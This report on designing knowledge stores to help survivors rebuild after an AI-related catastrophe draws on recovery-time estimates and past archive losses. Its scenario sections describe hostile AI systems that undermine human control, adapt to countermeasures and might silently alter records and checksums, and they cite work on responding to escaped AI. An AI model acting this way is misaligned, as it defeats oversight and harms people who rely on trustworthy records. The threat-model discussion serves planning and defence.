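# Preserving the knowledge needed to rebuild after an AI-related catastrophe

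## What a recovery store is and which AI catastrophes it could serve

A recovery store is a collection of knowledge that people set aside so that survivors of a collapse can rebuild from it. Collapse here means the loss of the industry, institutions and supply chains that a modern society needs, with some people still alive. Survivors might find the store when many people have died or moved away, factories have stopped, and nobody can order spare parts or antibiotics. They need to be able to read the text, have reason to believe it, and put it to use with the tools they have.

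Such collections have several names, including knowledge ark, repository and recovery kit, and range from a shelf of printed manuals to nickel plates on the Moon. A library or national archive may hold the same texts, but its readers live in a working society where they can look up a word, buy a chemical or call an expert. The readers of a recovery store may have none of that. A store does not replace the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway or other banks of living material, since instructions for growing wheat are of little use without seed.

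A recovery store can be attended, with people who check and repair it regularly, or unattended, in which case it has to last without maintenance. In Scientific American's *How to send a message to future civilizations*, Zander Rose, a former director of the Long Now Foundation, which plans on a scale of millennia, describes the choice as either writing on "giant stone tablets that last for thousands of years" or moving the data to a fresh medium every day, every year or every ten years. The tablets hold little and are hard to correct, while the copied data last only as long as people and machines keep copying them.

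In this report, a copy is a complete set of the store's text that could survive the loss of every other set, so two files on one hard drive count as one copy. A checksum is a short number computed from a text and used to check whether the text has changed. A crude one adds up the positions of the letters in the alphabet, so "ten drops" gives 111. If someone changes the dose to "two drops", the total becomes 130, and a reader who compares it with the recorded 111 knows that something is wrong. This method misses rearranged letters ("net drops" also gives 111), but better formulas catch them. No formula helps if a forger can change both the text and its checksum.

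### From the encyclopedia to the Moon

In Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Foundation", scholars at the edge of the galaxy compile an encyclopedia before a collapse they foresee. Two organisations founded in San Francisco in 1996 took opposite approaches to preserving knowledge, according to Scientific American. The Internet Archive, begun by the computer engineer Brewster Kahle, set out to save the whole web and now holds about a trillion pages on electronic media. The Long Now Foundation chose to keep a few things permanently, starting with samples of thousands of languages, and required that people be able to read them with the unaided eye. In 2012 the ceramicist Martin Kunze began Memory of Mankind, a collection of printed ceramic tablets in a salt mine at Hallstatt in Austria.

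Fewer proposals are aimed specifically at rebuilding. In a 2014 essay, the physicist Jens Niemeyer called for a repository that people could read and copy "without computers, data connections, or even electricity". Discussing the essay online, Niemeyer said a lunar copy would be useful as a spare but a poor choice as the only copy, like house keys left with a neighbour. Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*, also from 2014, sets out the minimum that people would need to reconstruct an industrial society, from farming and medicine to power generation. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026), a modelling study of how civilisations fall and recover, cites Dartnell in its case for "recovery kits". In its model, people can deliberately raise the fraction of knowledge, technology and resources that survives a collapse, and a curated collection of essential knowledge is one way to do so.

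The most ambitious schemes involve the Moon. The Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit, sent a library there on an Israeli lander that crashed in 2019, and landed another in February 2024. The second library contains Wikipedia, Long Now's language samples and a book of the illusionist David Copperfield's secrets, which suggests an aim closer to commemoration than to rebuilding. *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022) proposed a lunar data store that would receive updates from Earth by laser. It also argued for preserving the chronology of the disaster itself, so that survivors would take such risks more seriously than their predecessors did. After an AI catastrophe, people restarting old machines could also use that chronology to learn why the machines had been switched off.

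In December 2026 Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, told the American magazine Tablet that natural catastrophe, world war and uncontrolled AI threaten civilisation and that the chance of one of them is above zero, according to Kommersant's *Маск назвал три угрозы, способные уничтожить цивилизацию* (2026). He proposed keeping backup copies of knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space, and cited as a precedent the Western Roman Empire's loss of the skill of building aqueducts. InternetUA's *Ілон Маск хоче створити резервну копію знань людства на Місяці та Марсі* (2026) calls this history simplified, since crafts and engineering continued to develop in other parts of Europe and beyond. It adds that Musk has not explained which media would hold the knowledge or how later generations would access it. Access is the more serious problem for a recovery store, because survivors of a collapse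 will not have rockets to reach copies in space.

Musk lists AI alongside asteroids and wars, but AI poses an added risk for a store's designers to consider. Unlike an asteroid, which destroys archives by accident, a hostile AI system might target them deliberately or corrupt them while seeming to leave them alone.

### Four cases

The cases below are possibilities, not predictions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces several routes from an AI failure to permanent disaster, gives no probability for any of them, and warns that such possibilities "should not be confused with established forecasts". Governments still take the underlying risks seriously enough to commission regular reviews of them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, and its advisory panel included nominees from 29 nations, the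 UN, the OECD and the EU.

The first case is a pandemic or a war that AI made worse. AI might help someone develop a biological or chemical weapon, though Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes the review's finding that substantial uncertainty remains about how much the risk has grown, because such weapons are hard to produce in practice. AI could contribute to war less directly. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) includes a scenario in which an AI system causes longer and longer blackouts, and China blames the United States and threatens to intervene. A pandemic would leave libraries and tools intact but kill many of the people who knew how to use the tools. Since millions of books would also survive, the advantage of a recovery store would be that it selects and orders what people need into a short, tested sequence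 of instructions, which would be easier to use than a city library with no librarian. War would be harsher because it burns libraries as well.

An attack on digital systems, or a deliberate shutdown of them, would at first leave almost everyone alive but put records and machines out of reach. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI makes attacks on power and water systems easier, and notes that the large transformers on which grids depend can take years to replace. That delay could turn a blackout into a collapse. *The Loss of Control Playbook* assumes a milder blackout, in which 5 to 15 per cent of electricity demand in the EU and the United States goes unmet for three months, roughly 82 to 246 terawatt-hours. Losses on that scale would be terrible and expensive, but the grid would survive, and few people would need instructions for rebuilding it.

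Governments might also shut down infrastructure themselves. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes responses to AI systems that have escaped human control, ranging from isolating a single datacentre to shutting down power and production. The most extreme response would probably harm billions of people through lost medical care, food and water. Even a digital infrastructure outage of several days could cause severe supply-chain shocks. Governments could then restore power but leave networks and consumer devices disconnected indefinitely. People would have electricity but not be allowed to use computers, so a store on a hard drive would be useless to them. Gruetzemacher thinks governments are unlikely to choose anything so drastic unless the damage were close to existential, but a store's designers have to allow for it.

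Hostile AI systems might also operate for some time before anyone stopped them. Gruetzemacher uses the term adversarial loss of control for cases where an AI system intentionally undermines human control and adapts to people's countermeasures. Such a system could reach anything on a network. Scientific American observes that old bound journals in a library basement are almost impossible to alter, while a single keystroke changes a digital document. Tampering with archives is an extrapolation from Gruetzemacher's work, which lists datacentres, networks, robots, factories and power as infrastructure but does not mention libraries. The extrapolation is small, because records sit in the same datacentres. People can notice deleted records, but an altered drug dose is what engineers call a latent fault, damage that nobody has noticed yet, and the first sign of it may be a patient's death. Stopping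 the hostile systems could also mean shutting down networks and power, so survivors might have records they cannot trust and machines that do not work.

In the remaining case, a society that relies heavily on AI loses it suddenly without an attack, through a fault, a shutdown or a political decision. Gruetzemacher lists overdependence, with the loss of survival skills and of control over infrastructure, among the accidental ways of losing control. There is little evidence that this has begun. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* mentions initial findings that dependence on AI tools weakens critical thinking, but that is much less severe than a city losing the knowledge to run its waterworks. Survivors would have more to work with than in the other cases, and a store might help within days by giving operators instructions for running a plant by hand.

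The table gives design requirements for each of the four cases. The time spans and reader descriptions are planning assumptions based on the reasoning above, and nobody has measured them.

| Case | What survives | Who reads the store | How long after | With what equipment | What threatens the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic or war made worse by AI | Books, tools and buildings, fewer of them after a war; not many specialists | Small groups of literate adults without technical training, later their children | Months to several generations | Eyes, daylight, hand tools, salvaged engines; little or no electricity | Fire, damp, looting for fuel, death of the caretakers, bombing of cities |
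| Digital systems attacked or deliberately shut down | Most people at first, and printed matter; industry stalls as power and supplies fail | Engineers, nurses, farmers, local officials | Days to decades | Paper, hand tools, isolated generators; perhaps mains power without networks or computers | Any need for a computer or network; decay of unpowered media; official seizure or wiping of old devices |
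| Hostile AI systems stopped late | People and much equipment; digital records of doubtful accuracy | Technicians and officials deciding which records to trust | Weeks to years after people regain control | Suspect computers, a few clean ones, arithmetic by hand | Deletion or silent alteration of every connected copy and of its checksums |
| Heavy dependence on AI, then sudden loss | Nearly all people and machines; little practised skill | Operators and teachers who have never done the job unaided | Hours to months, then a generation of retraining | Almost everything, including ordinary computers while power lasts | Neglect during the years of dependence, outdated contents, indexes that only an AI system can search |

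These requirements conflict. The operator at the waterworks needs current instructions for the plant, which only an attended store can supply. An official sorting true records from false needs a copy that was out of reach before the trouble started, but any connection that caretakers use to update a store also gives others a way to tamper with it. The grandchildren of a pandemic's survivors may need to use a store whose caretakers died long ago. One collection could hardly meet all these needs, so they suggest an attended store for the early months, backed by sealed, unattended copies that are readable by eye.

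### When a store cannot help

Every row of the table applies only if there are living readers who are free to act on what they read. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes, and two of them rule this out. Extinction leaves no readers. Under permanent disempowerment, people might live in material comfort and could still read the store, but humanity would have lost meaningful influence over its future and any realistic way to regain it.

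A store might avert irreversible collapse, in which people may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to restore a viable civilisation. Whether a collapse is reversible depends partly on what the survivors have to work with. In Sienicki and Sienicki's illustrative chain of events, the last step before a permanent outcome is the failure of preservation or recovery, and this is the only step a store affects.

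Gruetzemacher draws a similar boundary using the international review's definition of loss of control, under which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". A store is useful where regaining control is extremely costly but still possible. Where it is impossible, Gruetzemacher recommends prevention, such as robots that stop working unless humans keep renewing their authorisation, or power stations that people can always shut down by hand. Some scenarios fall in between, because people have confined the AI systems without destroying them. Gruetzemacher holds that recovery can begin even then, though it will be harder. A store could serve those survivors too, as long as they can read it without switching anything back on.

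## Judging how much a store would help recovery

A recovery store would add little if survivors would rebuild within decades without it, but it could matter enormously if they would otherwise stay poor for good because they lacked knowledge. There is almost no historical evidence on how well survivors would do, because no disaster on record has killed a substantial fraction of the world's population. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, cites this lack of precedent as one reason to think civilisation might never fully recover, though it guesses that recovery is significantly more likely than not.

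### How long recovery might take

Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher on civilisational collapse, tried to estimate how long people would need to regain present technology if they fell back to hunting and gathering. She drafted the work between October 2019 and April 2020 under Lewis Dartnell's supervision. She published it unfinished more than two years later and warned that parts of it were probably substantially wrong.

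Rodriguez expects farming to return within years if the climate stays suitable, since people invented it separately in several regions after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago. Whether industry will return is harder to judge because it has arisen only once, and scholars disagree about whether ancient Rome and Song-dynasty China came close. She assumes industrialisation has the same small chance of starting each year. If Britain industrialised about when one should have expected, the average wait after farming begins is about 10,000 years. If Britain was lucky, with only a one-in-ten chance of industrialising so soon, the average is about 90,000 years.

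Survivors would start with advantages that the first farmers lacked. Rodriguez guesses how much each would speed up recovery:

| What survivors inherit | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Machines, scrap and buildings, but depleted natural resources | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Knowledge, mostly in books | 1.1 to 2 times |
| A healthier, faster-growing population | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
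| Distrust of technology after it caused a catastrophe | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplying these factors gives a recovery roughly 3 to 90 times faster than the original development. Dividing the average waits by those figures gives her best guess of 100 to 3,700 years and her pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years. Both ranges understate the uncertainty because they leave out chance variation around the average. If the chance of recovery were the same every year and the average wait were 3,700 years, there would be a 1 in 20 chance of recovery taking more than 11,000 years.

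The table is discouraging for anyone planning a store. Surviving knowledge at most doubles the speed of recovery, while institutions and values, whose effect Rodriguez calls very speculative, multiply it by five to ten. But the two categories overlap, since her example of a cultural advantage is the scientific method, which a book can explain.

Other guesses differ widely. One reader of the draft guessed 200 years, half to reach something like ancient Athens and half to industrialise, because inventing things was the slow part of history and survivors would find existing inventions around them. Another reader, answering a similarly hopeful comment, pointed out that the most accessible fossil fuels and phosphate rock are gone. *How long until recovery after collapse?*, part of the research review *Existential Crunch*, calls its estimate an educated guess and notes that the answer also depends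 on what counts as recovered. Rodriguez came to think lasting stagnation somewhat more likely than she had when writing, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

### What a faster recovery is worth

Rodriguez estimates the chance that humanity would recover before a natural cause, such as an asteroid or supervolcano, drove it extinct. If recovery and extinction each have a constant yearly chance, the probability that recovery comes first is E ÷ (E + T), where E is the average wait for extinction and T the average wait for recovery. The human genus has survived long enough to suggest a natural extinction risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, so she sets E at 870,000 years. If recovery takes 10,000 years on average, the probability is 870,000 ÷ 880,000, or about 99 per cent. For her faster recovery times, it ranges from 97 to 99.99 per cent.

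If a store shortened recovery by 1,000 years, and the extinction risk were 1 in 870,000 a year, it would lower the survivors' risk of extinction by about 0.1 percentage points (1,000 ÷ 870,000). That saving is a generous assumption. A store that made recovery one and a half times as fast would save about 1,200 years if recovery would otherwise take 3,700, but only 33 if it would take 100.

The result depends on the extinction rate. Rodriguez also tries 1 in 14,000 a year, an upper limit based only on the survival of *Homo sapiens*, and her lowest odds of recovery drop to 32 per cent. Shortening recovery by 1,000 years would then raise the odds by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points on her best-guess timescales. The researchers who calculated that limit think the true natural rate is almost certainly lower. But neither rate includes man-made dangers, and an AI catastrophe could leave some behind,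 such as engineered pathogens or AI systems that people had confined but not destroyed.

If the lower rate is about right, most of a store's value comes from shortening hardship and shaping what people rebuild. A recovery that took a thousand years would span about forty generations. Life expectancy was about 35 in 1800 and is over 70 now, and Rodriguez credits much of the gain to simple measures such as toilets, handwashing and a drink of sugar, salt and clean water for people with diarrhoea. Survivors who knew these measures could prevent many early deaths long before they had factories.

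Shaping the new society is harder than passing on technical knowledge. Dartnell told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he drafted a ten-step guide to democracy for *The Knowledge* but threw it away, because whoever has the biggest gun would make those decisions. He thinks technical knowledge is useful across more societies, since everyone needs food and strong materials.

### A model of repeated collapse

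*Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, the 2026 study that recommends recovery kits, seems to give a store firmer support. Celia Blanco, Jacob Haqq-Misra and George Profitiliotis simulated ten imagined futures over 1,000 years, partly to find out how often a civilisation would be active enough for distant astronomers to detect. Each society uses a fixed amount of resources and adds a fixed amount of technology every year. It collapses when the resources run out or a random disaster strikes. It then loses part of its technology, lies dormant and restarts with a fraction of its original resources, which the researchers call the recovery fraction.

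In one future, Ouroboros, the society starts with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it lasts about 615 years. After 70 dormant years it restarts with 35 per cent of the original stock, or 280 units, which last another 215 years. It is then dormant again until year 970 and active for the rest of the 1,000-year period, which makes it active for about 86 per cent of the time. If it restarted with 60 per cent of the original stock instead, the second collapse would come after year 1,000 and the society would be active for 93 per cent of the period.

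Blanco and her colleagues count preserved knowledge towards the recovery fraction, and add that a store would shorten the dormant period if later people could work out what it meant. When they varied one setting at a time, the recovery fraction and the rate of resource use made the biggest difference in nearly every collapse-prone future.

Their equations do not support extending that result to a store of knowledge. The recovery fraction refills only the stock of resources, and technology has no effect on resources anywhere in the model. The setting closest to preserved knowledge is the share of technology that survives a collapse, which the researchers left out of the comparison because its effect was negligible. In Ouroboros, a collapse could wipe out all technology without changing any of the dates above. Taken literally, the finding favours saving fuel and materials over books.

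The researchers also chose the model's recovery settings to fit each story, with no observations to draw on. In the seven futures that always collapse, they set the dormant period at 40 to 100 years, whereas Rodriguez's best guess for the time needed to regain present technology starts at 100 years. Recovery always happens on schedule, so the simulation cannot show whether a collapse might be permanent or how many years a store would save.

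### Would ordinary libraries be enough?

The main objection to a store is that the world already has millions of libraries. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours raised this with Dartnell in 2022, adding that survivors of a pandemic could also take abandoned machines apart to see how they worked. Rodriguez counts 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 700,000 of them in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear allies. About 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and have very dry regions, where books could last for centuries.

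Harvard University reached a similar conclusion after the Second World War. Its president, James Conant, asked the chief librarian, Keyes Metcalf, about microfilming the essential record of civilisation and burying perhaps ten copies around the country. Metcalf drew up a rough plan for 500,000 volumes, or 250 million pages. They dropped the idea, partly for fear of causing panic and partly because they expected enough books to survive in university towns that no bomb would hit.

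Dartnell accepts that survivors could copy a piston or a crank from a wrecked car, but he argues that nobody has arranged libraries for beginners. A textbook may explain how industry does something now, but a reader with hand tools needs the intermediate steps. For his own research, he downloaded about ten gigabytes of manuals on simple technology for poor regions and found 80 per cent of it useless and about 5 per cent "absolute gold dust". He had a computer, scientific training and enough to eat while he sorted the material, all of which survivors might lack.

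People learn less from leftover machines and buildings than from books. Roman concrete buildings stood for centuries, yet by Rodriguez's account people had mostly lost the technique for making concrete until 1824. She thinks having books would prevent such a loss from happening again, but says she may overestimate what survivors can learn from books.

The objection refutes one argument for a store, that it would hold the last copy of what humanity knows. A short, ordered guide may still save time when time is scarce, but nobody has measured how much. Dartnell wanted to put engineers and scientists on an island with basic tools for a year and film the result, but no broadcaster made the programme. He also points out that a realistic drill would need thousands of people and years of work. A smaller trial could give one group a town library and another a curated guide, and time both on the same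 tasks.

### Could a collapse be permanent?

If some collapses are permanent, Rodriguez's odds of recovery are too high. A store could then be worth far more than the time it saves, if a lack of knowledge is what keeps survivors from rebuilding.

One argument is that a small population might not be able to sustain complex technology. *With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023) is about falling birth rates, but its economics applies equally to a sudden loss of population. A small population has fewer specialists and fewer people having new ideas, and it spreads fixed costs, such as that of a drug factory, over fewer customers. Geruso and Spears cite the economist Charles Jones, whose mathematics shows that progress could stop altogether in a shrinking population. They use ten million births a year, about 7 per cent of today's number, as an admittedly arbitrary marker of a world that might be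 too small for complex technology. A pandemic that killed 90 per cent of people would bring the world close to that level at once.

A store of knowledge would help with only part of recovery. Any number of people can use an idea without using it up, so survivors with a good manual would not have to rediscover germ theory. But a manual cannot supply the thousands of specialists needed to make a vaccine, or the customers needed to pay for the factory.

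The population might not grow back either. *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2025) compares three standard models of how many children people have. In Alexandrie's summary, only the Malthusian model, in which more food per person leads to more children, clearly predicts a rebound after a pandemic that kills people but spares machinery. None predicts a rebound after a disaster that destroys people, machinery and natural resources in equal proportion, because each survivor would have as much land and equipment as before, and so the same economic reasons for having children. Land usually survives a war, which weakens the second result. Still, two-thirds of people already live in countries where birth rates are too low to keep the population steady, and Geruso and Spears know of no automatic force that would raise them.

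Materials are a smaller obstacle than they first appear. Dartnell thinks survivors would struggle to find oil but not coal, much of which lies near the surface. Rodriguez notes that one American surface mine produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. Charcoal can replace coal for smelting, as it does in part of Brazil's steel industry. She thinks natural resources might be enough to rebuild once or even a few times, but is much less sure they would be enough after many collapses. Even in a first recovery, a store could make a real difference, because the old route to industry would no longer be the easiest and survivors would have no reason to know the alternatives. For example, people have already dug up most of the easily reached volcanic sulphur, but a store could explain how to get sulphur from pyrite, a common mineral.

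Hunger is another trap. Farmers who grow just enough to live on cannot risk a harvest on an untested method, so yields and population stay low. Tested instructions for crop rotation and fertiliser would lower that risk, but a store could do little if the climate were too hot for farming.

### Where a store would matter most

Of the four cases, a store would probably help most if people stopped hostile AI systems late. This ranking is an extrapolation from what each case leaves intact. The objection from libraries is weakest in this case. Printed books would still be sound, but plant manuals, drug formulations and maintenance records exist largely as files, and survivors could not tell which ones the systems had altered. Many people who could use a trustworthy copy would still be alive. Rodriguez thinks recovery becomes much harder once those who ran the old systems have died, so help in the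 first years matters more than the same help a century later.

A digital attack or shutdown would also cut engineers off from their files, but they could trust an offline backup if they had power to read it. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that recovery arrangements may depend on the infrastructure they are meant to replace. A repair manual that exists only online has this problem, as does a tractor that stops working without software updates, an example Wiblin raised with Dartnell. As long as people still had food and water, the worries about a shrunken population would not apply.

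If a society that depends on AI suddenly lost it, people would need instructions specific to each plant, which the operator could keep on site as part of ordinary emergency planning. A general store would add less.

Survivors of a pandemic or war might use a store the longest, perhaps for several generations, but they would also have the most alternatives in libraries. A store's organization and brevity would help most in small groups with no doctor or engineer, and least in a university town where the library and a few teachers had survived.

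## Finding out how earlier archives were lost

Whether survivors can rely on a town library or a purpose-built store depends on how collections of records are lost. In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, Baker, Shah and colleagues list causes of loss that help to classify past losses. They had web archives and photo-sharing sites in mind, so applying their list to paper, papyrus and seeds is an extrapolation, though most of it carries over easily.

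- Large-scale disaster: a flood, fire, earthquake or war.
- Human error: someone deletes the wrong files, loses tapes in transit or switches off the air conditioning in a server room.
- Component faults: something around the text fails, such as a power supply, a program or an outside company's service.
- Media faults: the material that carries the text decays. Manufacturers sold CD-ROMs as good for 75 to 100 years, but studies found that they often lasted two to five.
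- Obsolete hardware: the disc is sound, but nobody has a machine that can read it.
- Obsolete formats: the machine works, but no program can interpret what is on the disc. Camera makers' undocumented photo formats are an example.
- Loss of context: the text survives without its labels, its index or the key to its encryption.
- Attack: an outsider or an insider destroys, steals, censors or alters the contents.
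- Organisational failure: the body in charge closes, changes its purpose or forgets what it has.
- Economic failure: the money for upkeep runs out, perhaps only for a few years.

Losses often have several causes. Baker and colleagues describe a large IT company that closed a research lab and had its projects copied to tape and sent to another lab. Few people knew about the tapes, and nobody documented them. When researchers later wanted some of the data, no one could tell which tape held what, and there was too much to index again. The reorganisation and the missing labels together caused the loss. Almost every cause on the list can produce a latent fault like this one, which nobody notices until they need the data.

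A single event can also disable both the original and its backup. When the attacks of 11 September 2001 destroyed a data centre in New York, its backup across the river took over as planned. But chaos in the streets kept staff from reaching the second site, and it eventually stopped running. After a collapse, the caretakers of an attended store could easily be unable to reach it too.

### Fire, water and a hole in the ground

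On 12 July 1973, a fire broke out at the US National Personnel Records Center near St Louis, which kept the service files of former soldiers and airmen. *Burnt in Memory* (O'Neill and Seibert, 2013) estimates that it destroyed 16 to 18 million of the about 22 million files on the sixth floor. Staff recovered some 6.5 million, many of them charred or fused together. These figures do not quite add up because nobody had indexed the files. There were no duplicates or microfilm copies either, according to the National Archives' *The 1973 Fire, National Personnel Records Center*.

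The designers had knowingly left out sprinklers. In the 1950s they visited one records centre that had them and another that did not. Senior officials at the second insisted that leaks and burst pipes were a likelier danger than fire. They may well have been right about how often pipes leak, but wet files can be dried, so a leak does less permanent damage than a fire. The building also had more than 200,000 square feet of open storage with no barriers to stop a fire from spreading.

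Fire Engineering's *The National Personnel Records Center Fire* lists nine earlier fires in the building, from May 1972 onwards, that gave warning of the disaster. Seven were in restrooms, and the last, in a mop in a fifth-floor closet, came six days before the disaster. Officials had already begun to arrange a contract for sprinklers. According to iNFOnews' *A fire destroyed millions of veterans' records*, investigators never established how the big fire started, although they thought one man's carelessness was the most likely explanation.

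Much of the information also existed elsewhere. Workers removed more than 100,000 reels of daily military reports from the burning building, and within two weeks the government had told its agencies to stop throwing away anything that might document military service. Staff used these reports, pay vouchers, hospital files and veterans' claims to rebuild basic service histories for millions of people. They dried the wet files in vacuum chambers that an aircraft company had used to simulate space, removing about eight tons of water per load. In 2013 the centre still employed 32 people solely to answer requests about burned files. Survivors of a collapse would have no such chambers, and probably no other departments holding related records.

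Officials in South Korea faced the same choice between fire damage and water damage in 2025. On 26 September, workers were moving lithium batteries at the National Information Resources Service, the state data centre in Daejeon, when sparks flew between the racks. They had cut the power to only one of eight racks. State auditors found that unlicensed subcontractors had done the work, according to Herald Business's *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재”* (2026). The centre asked firefighters not to spray water for fear of damaging the computers, so they began spraying only three hours after the fire started.

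The fire knocked out 709 government systems. Engineers needed 95 days to restore services fully, and auditors put the damage at 351.1 billion won, almost six times the centre's own estimate, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). Recovery took this long even in a rich country at peace, with its specialists alive and its factories running.

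The worst loss was G-Drive, the online storage where officials kept their work files. Within a week the government judged it virtually unrecoverable, according to The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*. The centre had not backed it up because the data were bulky and unstructured. The auditors found that 237 of the 709 systems had kept the original and the backup in the same server room, although an early report, *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* (Jennings-Trace, 2025), had said that 95 of the 96 burned systems had backups. Only 54 of the 709 had a disaster-recovery system, and staff used just seven of those in the recovery.

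The fire service had wanted to inspect the building before the fire, but the centre refused because the server rooms were a security zone. Herald Business dates the refusal to May 2024 and The Korea Times to five months before the fire, and either date left time to act. Someone running a recovery store might refuse an inspection for the same reason, but the secrecy that protects it from thieves would also exclude people who could point out a fault. The government now plans disaster recovery for 97 main systems by 2028 and will close the Daejeon centre in 2030, according to ZDNet Korea's *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검* (2026).

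On 3 March 2009, groundwater and soil burst into the excavation for a new underground railway line in Cologne, and the city archive collapsed into the hole. Two people in neighbouring houses died. The archive had about 30 kilometres of shelved records, some more than a thousand years old. Workers recovered roughly 95 per cent of the material, much of it torn, soaked or in fragments, and restorers expect to spend decades cleaning it and piecing it together. Microfilm of part of the collection was stored in a disused mine near Freiburg, so some of the text would have survived even if the originals had been destroyed.

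The site was reasonable when the city opened the building in 1971. The danger came decades later from railway works nearby, so a single survey at the start would not have caught it. There were later warning signs. A church tower beside the same works tilted in 2004, and archive staff reported cracks in their own building in the months before the collapse.

### Losses without a disaster

Between 14 and 16 December 2021, a backup program at Kyoto University deleted about 34 million files, or 77 terabytes, from the storage of the university's supercomputer. According to Kyoto University's *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021), the loss affected 14 research groups, four of which could not recover their files from backup.

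The program included a command to delete its own log files more than ten days old. The supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, improved the program and renamed a variable to make the code easier to read. It then overwrote the old version while that version was still running. Partway through the run, the computer began reading the new text, in which the variable had no value yet. The delete command no longer pointed at the log folder, so it removed the researchers' old files. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the company's letter accepting full responsibility.

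The program deleted old files that nobody had touched lately, which make up most of an archive. It ran for 43 hours and deleted an average of about 220 files a second. A simple alarm on the total number of files might have prevented most of the loss. The earlier warning sign was a release procedure that let someone replace a running program that had permission to delete original files.

Kyoto University's *Notice of Resumption of Backups of the Supercomputer Systems* shows that the affected disks held the original files, though The Stack describes them as backup storage. The university had been copying the files to a second set of disks, and each backup deleted from that set any file missing from the originals. This kind of mirror protects against a broken disk but not against files being deleted by mistake. The university now keeps deleted files for about a week and advises researchers to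 copy important files to another system themselves.

The BBC's Domesday discs are the usual example of obsolescence. In 1986, nine hundred years after William the Conqueror's survey of England, the BBC published a new survey with contributions from about a million people, many of them schoolchildren. Reading its two large video discs required a particular microcomputer and a special player. The equipment cost thousands of pounds, so few schools bought it, and by the early 2000s working sets were scarce. Baker and colleagues list video discs of this size among media that remain "theoretically readable if only a suitable reader could be found".

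Little of the material on the BBC's 1986 Domesday discs was permanently lost, although popular retellings say the discs can no longer be read while the parchment of 1086 still can. By the end of 2002 researchers at the universities of Leeds and Michigan had written software that imitated the old computer, and in 2011 the BBC put much of the material on the web. The rescue took specialists, modern computers and some surviving players. Anyone could have foreseen the problem at the launch, because the discs depended on one unusual player that hardly anyone was buying.

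The Library of Alexandria is the most famous lost archive, but historians know little about it. The usual story is that a fire destroyed the library and the wisdom of the ancient world in one night. In *What Really Destroyed the Library of Alexandria?*, Moss (2026) asked two scholars who have studied the library, the papyrologist Roger Bagnall and the classicist Alexandra Schultz, about that story. Bagnall calls the library's history "myth all the way down". Estimates of its holdings run from 40,000 to 900,000 works, so nobody can say how much was lost.

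Julius Caesar is most often blamed for the loss of the Library of Alexandria. In 48 BC his soldiers set fire to ships in the harbour, and the flames spread into the city. The philosopher Seneca wrote that 40,000 books burned, and about 150 years after the fire Plutarch wrote that the whole library did. Bagnall argues that the fire may have burned a warehouse or a bookseller's stock, because the accounts place it some distance from the library's probable site. He adds that Alexandria still had a library under the Romans. The story that a caliph burned the books in the seventh century to heat the city's baths first appears in medieval texts, and Schultz says scholars regard it as invented. Berti and Costa note that the accounts of the library's end span six centuries.

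Bagnall thinks neglect is more likely than fire. Papyrus rots and moulds in damp air, and insects and mice eat it, so a library on the Egyptian coast had to keep recopying its books. In the third century AD the Roman Empire went through military crisis and currency collapse, prefects changed often, and budgets probably shrank. On Baker's list this would be economic and organisational failure, followed by media faults. The evidence is indirect, because the wormholes and complaints about moth-eaten documents come from other collections, and archaeologists cannot dig at the site, which is either under water or beneath a military zone. Still, neglect requires no unusual event, whereas each of the fire stories depends on late testimony.

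If Bagnall is right, the warning sign would have been a drop in the number of new copies. It would have been easy to miss, because a library can stop copying for a generation before its readers notice much decline in the collection.

### Two collections that survived

On 9 October 2024 visitors to the Internet Archive saw a pop-up message saying that someone had hacked it. Intruders had taken the details of about 31 million user accounts, and a flood of junk traffic was knocking the site offline at the same time. Staff shut the site down to secure it, and within days they restored read-only access to the Wayback Machine, the Archive's collection of old web pages. The stored collections were intact. The intruders reportedly got in with a login token that had been exposed in a configuration file for nearly two years. Attackers had also flooded the site with traffic that May.

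These attackers wanted people to know what they had done. A forger could use the same ability to change what visitors see, but would not put up a message. Baker and colleagues warn that researchers concentrate on short, intense attacks, while archives face slow, subversive ones, often by insiders, whose results may never be discovered. They cite officials who altered US government websites to fit the administration's views. So even if no well-known archive has been ruined by quiet tampering, that is only weak reassurance about hostile AI systems.

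The clearest success is the seed collection of the International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas, which kept about 150,000 samples of wheat, barley, lentils and other crops near Aleppo in Syria. In 2008, three years before the civil war, the centre began sending duplicates to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway, and it continued as the fighting came closer. The centre lost safe use of the site, but the collection was not destroyed, contrary to some headlines. In 2015 it made the first withdrawal in the vault's history, about 38,000 samples, and planted them in Lebanon and Morocco. It made more withdrawals in 2017 and 2019, and has been sending fresh seed back to Svalbard to restore the duplicates.

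Shipping was already routine when the war began, so nobody had to decide in a crisis what to save. The unrest of 2011 was a warning, but much of the work was done by then. The duplicates were in another country, beyond the reach of the war. Under the vault's rules, depositors keep ownership of what they deposit, so there was no dispute about who could open the boxes. The centre's records identified what was in them.

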